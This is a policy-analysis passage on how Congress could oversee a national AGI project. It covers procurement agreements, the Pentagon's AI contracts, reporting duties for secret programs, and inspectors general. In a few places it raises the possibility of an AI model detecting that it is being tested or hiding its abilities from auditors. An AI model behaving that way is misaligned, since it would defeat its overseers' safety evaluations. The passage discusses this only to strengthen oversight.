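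A separate Senate bill would consolidate the approval levels above $100 million, which currently include the 30-day notice, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to modify other transaction authority, and for other purposes*. Agreements for a national AGI project would be among those most affected by any change to that notice.

The statute is stricter about buildings. A pilot program lets the Pentagon prototype new construction methods at military facilities, but the Pentagon can start only two projects a year, and all projects together cannot exceed $300 million. Neither limit applies to repairs. The program ends in September 2030. A large government data center would not fit within these limits, so it would still need the ordinary approval for military construction.

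### How Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, Laye's model for an AI program, relied heavily on other transaction agreements. According to GAO, the Pentagon awarded about $9 billion through them for Covid-19 vaccine development and manufacturing in fiscal 2020, after adjusting for inflation. The Army committed another $3.4 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2021.

In March 2020, section 13006 of the CARES Act let senior officials delegate their approval of Covid-related other transaction agreements. It also let agencies notify Congress as soon as practicable after an agreement began, instead of 30 days in advance.

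The Army made several of the largest awards through a consortium, a group of companies and universities that had joined to work on medical defenses against biological and other weapons. Advanced Technology International, a nonprofit in South Carolina, managed the consortium. It collected proposals, handled the paperwork and signed agreements with the companies the Army selected. Because the consortium already existed, the Army did not have to set up a new pool of suppliers during a pandemic.

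NPR reported in September 2020 that more than $6 billion in vaccine money had gone through the manager. The awards included $1.95 billion for Pfizer and $1.6 billion for Novavax. Pfizer's "prototype" was a demonstration that it could manufacture and deliver 100 million doses to the government, which also had an option to buy 500 million more. An AGI project could similarly describe its first full-scale training run as a prototype.

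The federal spending database listed the consortium manager as the recipient of these awards, so anyone searching for the vaccine makers would have missed them. In July 2021, GAO found that decision-makers had limited insight into which companies were doing the work under consortium agreements. The government later released the vaccine agreements with parts blacked out. Pfizer's agreement left out the usual government rights over inventions from federally funded work. Pfizer had a reasonable argument for excluding them, because it had paid for its own vaccine development.

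The program succeeded, and Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorization in December 2020. GAO reported that the vaccine agreements took between 27 days and eight months to award. But the Army bought Moderna's vaccine under a standard contract, and regulators authorized it only a week after Pfizer's. Emergency rules can also speed up standard contracts. The record supports using flexible agreements in a crisis but does not show that the vaccines would have been late without them.

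Congress could also judge Warp Speed by its results, even without detailed cost records. It knew how many doses the government was buying, regulators tested whether they worked, and the public could see them arrive. An AGI project might produce a secret model whose abilities are hard to test, so Congress would depend more on cost records.

### The four AI agreements

The Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would help the department develop AI "workflows" for national security missions. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI.

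The Pentagon's four agreements were each too small to require advance notice to Congress. Together they could reach $800 million, but the $500 million threshold applies to each agreement separately. The Pentagon had a good reason to sign four, since it could compare competing models and avoid depending on one supplier. But an AGI project could also stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several companies, whether or not it intended to avoid the notice.

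By late 2026 the four companies' positions had diverged. On August 31 the Pentagon announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon early in the year because it would not drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

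The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because it had other suppliers. An AGI project that had merged the leading companies' research teams would have no other supplier if the government and the company disagreed about how to use the model. It would therefore need to settle, before training began, which uses the company could forbid and who would keep the model if the partnership ended.

The public learned more about the agreements only because The Intercept, a news organization, sued for the records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies. The records also show that the Pentagon wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say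 No*).

The military has reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that will not discuss weapons is of little use to an analyst studying enemy weapons. But refusals are also one of the safeguards against misuse. Because they fear coups, Forethought's researchers would worry far more about a contract with terms requiring obedience than about an expensive one. The prototype statute does not require officials to send such terms to Congress.

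Other transaction agreements can make companies' confidential proposals harder to obtain. Under the statute on research agreements, certain information that companies submit is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act for five years. By then, any AI model described in a proposal would probably be obsolete.

### What the Pentagon cannot count

Since 2019 the Pentagon has sent Congress an annual report on its prototype agreements, but GAO found that the department could not tell Congress how many prototypes led to production. The department has no systematic way to track standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements, so it asks contracting officials to report them by hand. Its report for fiscal 2023 listed 48 such contracts, but only seven were actually standard production contracts. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request.

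The government's database also still names some consortium managers in place of the companies doing the work, the same problem that hid the vaccine makers. Consortia received about half of the money for prototype agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The government added fields for the companies' names in 2022, but 395 of the 2,431 records that GAO checked from fiscal 2023 and 2024 still named the manager. Under some agreements, the database copies the original recipient's name into every later award and officials cannot change it, though they usually have the right names in their own files.

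The Pentagon also cannot say how much of the money reaches newcomers. About 94 percent of it went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor had a significant role, but that company could be a subcontractor with a small share. In most of the 18 weapons programs GAO examined that used prototype agreements, the main contractor was an established defense company such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin.

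The department agreed to fix both the production data and the consortium records. Congress could require the same information for an AGI project before the first award, when there would be few agreements to track.

### Is the speed worth the lost data?

Many officials told GAO that other transaction agreements saved time. One said companies usually need one or two months to submit a proposal, compared with three to six under a standard contract. Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter. These savings are considerable in AI, where companies release new models every few months.

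The time savings are not guaranteed. Awards in the 18 weapons programs took one to 16 months, and the Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because the two sides may have to negotiate every term. One program that later moved to a standard contract needed up to three months to meet the additional requirements. GAO relied mainly on officials' estimates, so its findings do not show how long similar standard contracts would have taken.

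A flexible agreement cannot fix a bad plan either. Microsoft won a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled the program back and planned a new competition after committing about $1.4 billion. The Army's losses were limited because it had committed only a small part of the total.

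The best argument for these agreements is that some companies would otherwise refuse to work with the government. A startup that expects a $2 million award has little reason to buy a special accounting system and hire lawyers to learn procurement rules. If it stayed away, the government would lose the startup's ideas, and established defense companies would face less competition.

That argument is weaker for the main contracts in a national AGI project. A company expecting billions of dollars a year could easily afford a compliant accounting system and would have a strong incentive to install one. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and a simpler accounting system would not have resolved that dispute.

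The Pentagon's own choices suggest a similar division. Ten of the 18 weapons programs had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see more of the contractors' costs. Army leaders told some officials that their programs were too expensive for other transaction agreements. An AGI project could likewise use other transaction agreements for early experiments and small suppliers, and standard contracts for its largest purchases. That division could be hard to apply to its first large training run, which might be both an experiment and one of its largest purchases.

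### Clauses for an AGI project

Congress could let the project use other transaction agreements for large purchases and still require some of the protections in standard contracts. A law creating the project could include these terms:

- GAO can examine the records of the main company and every major subcontractor, including suppliers of chips and cloud computing, without an exemption for newcomers or a three-year limit.
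- A company discloses its actual costs whenever the project buys from it without competition above a set amount.
- The defense committees receive 30 days' notice of large production agreements as well as prototypes, and officials add related agreements together when they apply the threshold.
- The project's records name every company that does the work and the amount it receives, even if a consortium manager signs the agreement.
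- A company cannot withdraw without the government's consent, and must help transfer its work if the agreement ends.
- Someone outside the project confirms that a model has passed its safety tests before officials can declare the prototype successful and move to production.
- The committees receive any terms that set how often a model may refuse requests or which uses the company forbids.

The subcontractor clause would be especially useful because most of the money for training a model could go to suppliers. Suppose the project pays an AI company $1 billion, and the company pays $800 million of it to a cloud provider. An auditor with access only to the AI company's books would find an $800 million invoice, but could not tell what the computing had cost to provide or whether the provider had used some of the machines for other customers. The current GAO clause covers anyone who takes part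 in the work, but its exemptions apply to subcontractors too.

These requirements would slow the project somewhat and might drive away a few suppliers. Congress could limit these effects by exempting small agreements, but it would have to prevent officials from splitting large ones to qualify.

Emergencies are a greater threat to the clauses, since Congress suspended advance notice within weeks of the start of the pandemic. Congress could plan for this in the original law by allowing notice soon after an urgent agreement is signed. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a 2025 House proposal by Guest, would have required the Department of Homeland Security to inform Congress within 72 hours of using an other transaction agreement for AI. A similar rule would let an AGI project sign an urgent agreement immediately and still inform the committees within days.

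## What would Congress be told, and when?

Congress would learn from contract notices what an AGI project was buying, but not how its models were developing. Special access programs, intelligence activities, covert actions and large weapons purchases each carry their own duty to inform Congress, and an AGI project could trigger several of these duties or none. Unless Congress passed a dedicated law specifying which duties applied, the president's officials would mostly decide, because they would choose the project's agency, level of secrecy and stated purpose.

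### A special access program

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. Those committees are Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber, plus the two Appropriations subcommittees on defense.

The same law requires two annual reports. By February 1 the secretary of defense lists new programs, justifies their secrecy, estimates their total cost and identifies similar programs or technologies. By March 1 the secretary reports on every special access program in the budget, with a brief description, the main milestones, past spending and cost estimates that run four years beyond the budget request. Committee members could use these reports to track an AGI project's spending closely. But the reports need not include test results, and a one-paragraph description could meet the requirement even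 if the project had built the most capable AI model in the world.

The two reports may no longer be required. According to a note in the Code, the duty to send them ended on December 31, 2021, under an earlier law that cut back the Pentagon's recurring reports. The committees can still demand the figures when they write the Pentagon's budget, but restating the duty in a law creating the project would be safer. The note does not affect the 30-day rule.

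The secretary can also leave details out of a report after finding that including them would harm national security. Officials call a program treated this way "waived". The secretary must still give the missing details, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, at most 12 people in total. As written, the power to omit details covers the reports but not the 30-day notice.

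The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, has almost identical rules under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. But its head can also waive the 30-day wait, so a president who put an AGI project there could start it immediately. Only the senior members of the defense committees would have to be told the details.

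### An intelligence activity

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. Congress had used the same phrase for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires an agency's report of a significant planned activity or significant failure to be in writing and to explain why the matter is important. Agencies must also hand over material that either committee requests.

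This duty is broader than the one for special access programs because it covers failures as well as budgets. It is also vaguer, because the law sets no deadline in days, lets agencies judge what is significant, and requires them to have "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. The law also states that the committees do not have to approve an activity before it starts.

Agencies sometimes notify only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* calls these "Gang of Four" notifications. They are based on custom rather than statute, so a committee that objected would have the better legal argument.

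Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programs, called controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the director of national intelligence to brief the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders on each one at least twice a year, and whenever one of those committees or leaders asks.

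A model that the National Security Agency trained to sift intercepted messages would clearly count as an intelligence activity, but a general-purpose model that the Energy Department trained for the whole government might not, even if intelligence agencies later became its heaviest users.

### A covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. Training a model in the United States would not meet this definition, but using the model to secretly disable a Chinese data center might.

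The president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must normally send this finding to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the finding to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must then give the other committee members a general description and, within 180 days, either show them the finding or give the eight written reasons for continuing to withhold it.

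A president can also give no advance notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and provide an explanation. An earlier law used the same phrase, and in 1986 President Reagan went about ten months without telling the committees about his finding on arms sales to Iran. They learned of it only after the press reported the sales.

Even the sabotage of a data center could fall outside these rules, because Congress has classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which the definition of covert action excludes. The armed services committees would generally hear of an attack by the military's Cyber Command within 48 hours afterward, whereas the intelligence committees would normally hear of a CIA attack beforehand.

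Under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency may spend money from outside congressional appropriations only on activities that it reports to the committees under agreed procedures. This rule could cover the private money in Harris and Harris's plan. But if investors paid an AI company directly, the agency would not be spending the money, and the rule probably would not apply.

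### An ordinary acquisition program

The Pentagon has long sent Congress annual Selected Acquisition Reports on the cost, schedule and performance of its most expensive weapons. Under the Nunn-McCurdy rules, it must also notify Congress if a program's cost per unit rises at least 15 percent above the current estimate. At 25 percent, the secretary of defense must end the program or certify that it is essential and that its management and new cost estimates are sound.

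These rules suit missiles better than an AGI project, which might produce only one model and so have no meaningful cost per unit. The project could also stay within budget while its model became dangerous. The secretary can also remove a program from this system by designating it a "highly sensitive classified program". An AGI project secret enough to become a special access program would be a likely candidate for that designation.

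Congress has recently reduced the number of programs that get this attention. The 2026 defense act raised the thresholds for a "major system" from $115 million to $275 million in research spending and from $540 million to $1.3 billion in procurement, according to HKA, a consulting firm. An early AI program with a $200 million research budget would have met the old definition but not the new one. The act also moves the Pentagon from overseeing individual programs to managing portfolios, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). If reports to Congress followed the same pattern, a portfolio's total could hide an overrun on a training run.

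None of these duties would apply to an openly acknowledged project run by a civilian science office. The congressional committees overseeing it would receive budget documents and could call officials to testify, much as they do with the Genesis Mission.

### One training run under different rules

A periodic report is due on a set date, while an event-triggered report is due only when a particular event occurs. A notice-and-wait rule requires officials to tell Congress about an action and then wait before taking it.

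Suppose the Pentagon has run an AGI project as a special access program for two years. It sends Congress its annual report on March 1 and begins a $3 billion training run on March 2. On June 2, tests show that the unfinished model can do most of an AI researcher's job. The run ends on August 31.

| Rule | When Congress hears | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Annual special access report | The following March 1 | Costs, milestones and a brief description |
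| Briefing twice a year, as for controlled access programs | About September 1 | The project's activities and results over six months |
| Quarterly report | About June 1, then September 1 | The run in June; the test result in September |
| "Fully and currently informed" | Probably before March 2 if officials consider the run significant; no fixed deadline for the test result | The main facts and why they matter |
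| Nunn-McCurdy notice | Only if costs rise enough | The overrun |
| Report within 72 hours of a listed event | By March 5 and June 5 | The start of the run, then the test result |
| 30-day notice and wait before each large run | By January 31 | The plan for the run |

Only the first, fourth and fifth rules in the table could apply to a Pentagon project today, and the fifth would not apply if the secretary had taken the project out of the acquisition system. The existing 30-day wait for special access programs would not cover the run, because it applied when the program began two years earlier.

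Under the annual rule, the test result, which is the most important news in the example, would reach Congress nine months late, if officials mentioned it at all. The 30-day notice would give members time to question the plan, but it would come before there was a result to report. Congress would therefore need both notice and a waiting period before large runs, and reports triggered by events during them.

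Thirty days gives Congress enough time to hold a closed hearing, demand documents or threaten next year's budget, but rarely enough to pass a law, which the president could veto anyway. If the project sent a notice on August 1, the thirty days could run out before members returned from their summer recess, so Congress might count only days when it is in session, as it does under the Impoundment Control Act. The wait need not leave expensive chips idle, because the project could send the notice while still preparing the run.

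Congress could also bar spending on a training run until a waiting period ends. For one group of secret programs, section 3348 of Title 50 requires notice to congressional leaders, a 30-day delay and a briefing before officials can spend anything. Officials who ignored a similar rule for training runs would be spending money without legal authority, which is more serious than sending a report late.

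### Which events should trigger a report?

Reaching AGI would be a poor trigger for a report to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting on AGI at the Capitol, where about 80 people from government, industry and research found the term too ambiguous for assessing risk. Participants preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. Official labels are no more reliable. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

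Hastings-Woodhouse's triggers, based on computing power and listed capabilities, would leave officials less room for interpretation. Covert action law offers another useful model, requiring the president to consider whether a new step spends significant funds, risks lives or requires wider authority for research and development when deciding if it needs fresh notice. A similar list for an AGI project could include giving a model access to new systems or letting it direct its own research.

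Letting officials decide what is significant enough to report to Congress would be risky if they put speed first. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agreed might honestly conclude that a worrying test result was not significant enough.

Congress already requires some reports on military AI to be made when specific events occur. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of AI provisions in the annual defense acts, describes two such requirements in the act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. A team writing standards for assessing the Pentagon's AI models must brief the committees within 30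 days of reaching each major milestone.

Neither would cover a national AGI project's training runs. The assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and systems still solely in research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these exclusions could leave out some of the most powerful systems.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The same act created the first Pentagon body with a legal mandate to plan for AGI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed it in July 2025 in the U.S. Senate bill *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). By December, it had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the compromise bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

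The full provision is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws. The secretary of defense had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members all come from the Pentagon and the armed forces. They must meet at least once every three months.

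The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess whether US adversaries are pursuing it. Its strategy must also cover how humans could override AI and how much money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need. The act does not define AGI.

The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee has no further deadlines in the 11 months between then and its expiry on December 31, 2027.

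The committee had produced nothing public by early December 2026. As of June 30, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had established it, and no sign of a meeting appears to have emerged since. The Pentagon may still be complying with the act, because it does not have to announce the committee's creation and the report is not yet due. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have demanding jobs.

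In a March letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days, though a letter from one senator creates no legal duty to answer. He also suggested that the committee study whether AI could rapidly improve itself, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how well the United States could detect secret AI development in China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

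The January report could still be valuable. If the Pentagon is considering an AGI project of its own, Congress may first read about it in the report's estimate of money and infrastructure. But the committee has no duty to report that a project has begun or that one of the project's models has failed a safety test.

### Could Congress use the information?

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, received legally sensitive information about a secret surveillance program at an early stage, but could do almost nothing with it. After the briefing, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter.

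Briefings on an AGI project would be at least as hard to follow. A member might hear that a model had passed its safety tests without knowing to ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and staff also need individual permission to learn about a special access program. For a waived program, officials could limit that permission to a few staff who are experts in budgets or law rather than machine learning.

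Congress had its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran 2026) argues that Congress should rebuild it. GAO now has a science and technology team that does some of the same work. Neither the office nor the team would help with a secret project unless Congress also secured access for their experts, so a law creating the project could require every access list to include a minimum number of technical staff.

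The information would also be split among committees. The armed services committees might see the project's costs, the intelligence committees the evidence about China, and the energy committees the plans for power plants. Anyone judging whether to pause a training run would need both the safety results and the intelligence on China. AI already involves many committees. A House task force on the subject drew its 24 members from 20 committees, according to its leaders' statement in PYMNTS.

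### A joint committee

In November 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for a temporary committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The paper's main concern is AI that automates AI research, a danger the center considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. This concern applies to private companies as well as to a government project.

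A joint committee could let one group of members see the costs, safety results and intelligence together, and those members could hire a shared technical staff. The House and Senate can create such a committee by resolution. But the laws on secret programs direct reports to the defense and intelligence committees by name, and a resolution could not add a new committee to that list. Congress would have to pass a law or rely on the executive branch to share the reports voluntarily.

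The Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction is a discouraging precedent, because it shows that special procedures can protect an agreement from delay but cannot produce one. Congress created the committee by law in August 2011, gave it 12 members split equally between the parties, and guaranteed that any plan it approved would get a quick vote in both chambers without amendments. Its members gave up in November without agreeing on a plan.

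An equal number of Democrats and Republicans would not guarantee a balance of opinion on AI either. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans seeking to constrain AI development, and another of pragmatists from both parties seeking to speed up its adoption. Party leaders could fill a committee from either alliance and still call it bipartisan. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy limited each party's membership but still became an advocate for the program it oversaw. Leaders could reduce that risk by choosing members who disagree about the pace of AI.

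### A commission

Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and a former Commerce Department adviser, proposes a bipartisan commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). Its members would be committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and business, including AI developers. It would deliver its first report in six months. Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for that report.

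Her commission would examine what the government needs to be able to do, what AI developers should be responsible for, how information about risks should be shared, and which international agreements are most urgent. She cites the commission that reconsidered the CIA's role after the Cold War, and a private task force whose early work on sharing intelligence contributed to the 9/11 Commission's report.

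Those examples support her claim that a group of experts can think quickly, but are weaker evidence that Congress can act quickly. The private task force produced its blueprint in six months because it did not have to wait for Congress to set it up. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months. Baird wrote in October 2026 that Congress should start at once so that its newly elected members would be ready to act by spring. If Congress created the commission in January 2027, the first report would not arrive until July.

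AI developers on the commission would know things that no other member did, but they would also help write rules for their own companies, some of which might seek contracts from a national project. Congress could let them testify and provide data without giving them votes.

Baird asks how developers should inform the government, how agencies should inform one another, and how the United States should inform its allies. For a national AGI project, the biggest gap in her proposal is that it does not ask how the government should inform Congress. The commission would need to address that question if the government became the developer. It could design a reporting system, but commissions normally disband after their final report, so it would not be able to review the reports.

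Congress might also create a commission to study AI's effects on the economy. A bill with sponsors from both parties and both chambers would do this and require a first report within seven months, according to MeriTalk. The commission's topics would include jobs, education and the government's own use of AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported for NPR that by September 2026 lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but passing a law might still be slow. Adding notice rules to the annual defense act would probably be faster than creating either body, because Congress passes that act every year and the committees that would receive the notices already exist.

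## Could an inspector general see inside a classified AGI project?

An inspector general has a legal right to see the records of an AGI project even if the project is classified. But the head of the department running the project could usually block an inquiry on national security grounds, and the president could dismiss the inspector general. Whether Congress found out would depend partly on which department ran the project.

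### The ordinary powers

The Inspector General Act of 1978, now codified in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, governs inspectors general in most large departments. It gives an inspector general timely access to all records and "other materials" that the agency has about its own programs. Another law can limit this access only if it expressly refers to the inspector general. The statute on special access programs does not, so an inspector general could insist on being added to a project's access list.

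The right covers only what the agency can obtain. If an AI company kept its training logs on its own computers, the inspector general might need a subpoena. Inspectors general can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from anyone outside the federal government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The Justice Department normally asks the court to do so, so a reluctant attorney general could delay enforcement.

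Employees can complain to an inspector general in confidence. The office needs their consent to name them unless naming them is unavoidable during the investigation. The law also forbids reprisals.

Twice a year, the inspector general sends a report to the department head, who must pass it to Congress within 30 days. If an auditor discovered on October 2 that managers had hidden a failed safety test, the report for that half-year would not be due under the U.S. Code until April 30, and Congress might not see it until May 30. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the inspector general must write immediately to the department head, who may add comments but must forward the letter to Congress within seven days.

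An inspector general can investigate and recommend but cannot halt a training run, so Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would need its board as well as its special inspector general.

### Who can block an inquiry?

| | Defense | Energy | CIA | Intelligence community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency head can block | Audits, investigations, subpoenas and access involving sensitive plans, intelligence or other security matters | Access to nuclear secrets, intelligence and counterintelligence | Any audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | Any audit, inspection, investigation or review |
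| Reason required | To preserve national security interests | To protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | To protect vital national security interests | To protect vital national security interests |
| First notice to Congress | From the inspector general, within 30 days | From the inspector general, up to 37 days later | From the director, within 7 days | From the director, within 7 days |
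| The agency head's reasons | To Congress, up to 30 days after the first notice | To the inspector general, within 7 days | In the director's notice | In the director's notice |
| Contractor staff | The inspector general can subpoena testimony | The inspector general can subpoena documents but not testimony | Must cooperate or risk losing their jobs or contract | Must cooperate or risk losing their jobs or contract |

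The secretary of defense has the broadest grounds for blocking an inspector general. The U.S. Code lists four specific kinds of sensitive information, then adds any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Almost everything in a secret AGI project could fit that last category.

The energy secretary has a narrower power under the U.S. Code to withhold information. The nuclear secrets it covers include information about weapons design and the production of nuclear material, so the training logs of a general-purpose model would not normally qualify. But if the project trained its model on weapons data or built it for an intelligence agency, the secretary could withhold much more.

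Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the CIA's director can block any investigation by the agency's inspector general but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within a week. The inspector general must alert those committees immediately if he or she has tried every way of getting an important document and failed.

The inspector general of the intelligence community, who works within the office of the director of national intelligence, has the clearest right to secret material. Under the U.S. Code, officials cannot deny this inspector general access solely because material is classified or compartmented. But the inspector general covers only programs the director is responsible for, which might not include an AGI project at the Pentagon or the Energy Department.

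A law creating an AGI project could combine the best of these rules. It could limit a block to a short list of subjects, as at the Energy Department, require reasons for it within seven days, as at the CIA, and let the inspector general compel testimony, as at the Pentagon. Congress could also omit the blocking power, as it has done before.

### A faster route for whistleblowers

Intelligence agency staff and contractors can use a quicker procedure to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

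In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, determined that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it to Congress on time, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it in late September after a public dispute. Trump dismissed him the following April. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is urgent.

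The procedure would still miss many complaints about an AGI project. An urgent concern normally has to involve an intelligence activity and cannot be just a difference of opinion on public policy. The U.S. Code gives employees and contractors of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies a similar route, but an engineer at a civilian laboratory would probably not qualify. Managers could also describe a dispute over whether a model was safe enough as a policy disagreement. Congress could avoid both problems by defining any credible report of a dangerous capability or hidden test results as an urgent concern.

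### GAO's limits

The president cannot unilaterally dismiss the comptroller general, who heads GAO for a 15-year term. GAO also has staff with security clearances who examine secret weapons programs. If the project were a Pentagon acquisition program or an Energy Department laboratory, GAO could probably see much of it.

GAO can sue most agencies that refuse to hand over records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access. In 1988 the Justice Department concluded that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities because Congress had given that job to its intelligence committees, but GAO disagrees.

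In 2010 Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The 2011 directive requires agencies to cooperate and not to refuse just because intelligence money pays for a program. But it generally keeps GAO from reviewing what it calls core activities, including collection, analysis and counterintelligence operations, if the intelligence committees oversee them. GAO could therefore ask how an agency bought its AI chips, but might not learn how the agency used the resulting model on intercepted messages.

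The law creating an AGI project could give GAO access to all the project's records, regardless of what the president called the work, and let it sue if officials refused access. GAO also needs access to the companies' books, which existing audit clauses in flexible agreements only partly provide. Even then, GAO would depend on congressional committees to request most of its reviews, and members who had heard nothing alarming might not ask for one.

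### What special inspectors general achieved

Congress sometimes creates an inspector general for one large program that spans several agencies. It created one for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008, about six years after the United States began paying for that work.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported to Congress every quarter. Its investigations led to more than 160 convictions, and its final report identified at least $26 billion in waste, fraud and abuse out of about $148 billion Congress had appropriated. Most of that money was already gone, so the $26 billion is not an estimate of savings.

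The law barred officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the foreign aid agency from blocking SIGAR's audits, investigations or subpoenas, but they could still make its work difficult. In 2017 the military classified figures SIGAR had been publishing on the size and losses of Afghan forces. After the Afghan government fell in 2021, the State Department and the aid agency stopped cooperating with several of SIGAR's inquiries for months. Such a ban is much less useful if officials can refuse to answer questions without consequence.

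The special inspector general for the 2008 bank rescue, Neil Barofsky, started sooner, but the Treasury had already paid out well over $150 billion when he took office in mid-December, two months after Congress passed the rescue. When the Treasury declined to make banks report how they were using the money, his office wrote to more than 360 of them to ask. An inspector of an AGI project could similarly question chip suppliers and cloud companies directly when officials would not.

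The Treasury also asked the Justice Department whether Barofsky was under the Treasury secretary's supervision, but later dropped the question. Over its life, his office's investigations helped recover about $11 billion and send roughly 300 people to prison.

Congress originally tied the closure of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to the amount of reconstruction money left, then set a closing date of January 31, 2026. That office has now closed. The bank rescue's inspector general was to last as long as the government held the assets it had bought, and closed in 2024. The special inspector general for pandemic recovery had a fixed five-year term that ended in March 2025, regardless of what work remained. For an AGI project, a rule like the one for the bank rescue would be safer than a fixed term. The inspector could stay until the government had no model,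 data center or contract left from the project.

These two offices mostly looked for fraud and waste, which auditors know how to find, and neither had to judge whether an AI system was hiding its abilities.

### Dismissals, vacancies and missing money

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning think tank, counts 15 dismissals among the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then in office. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave none.

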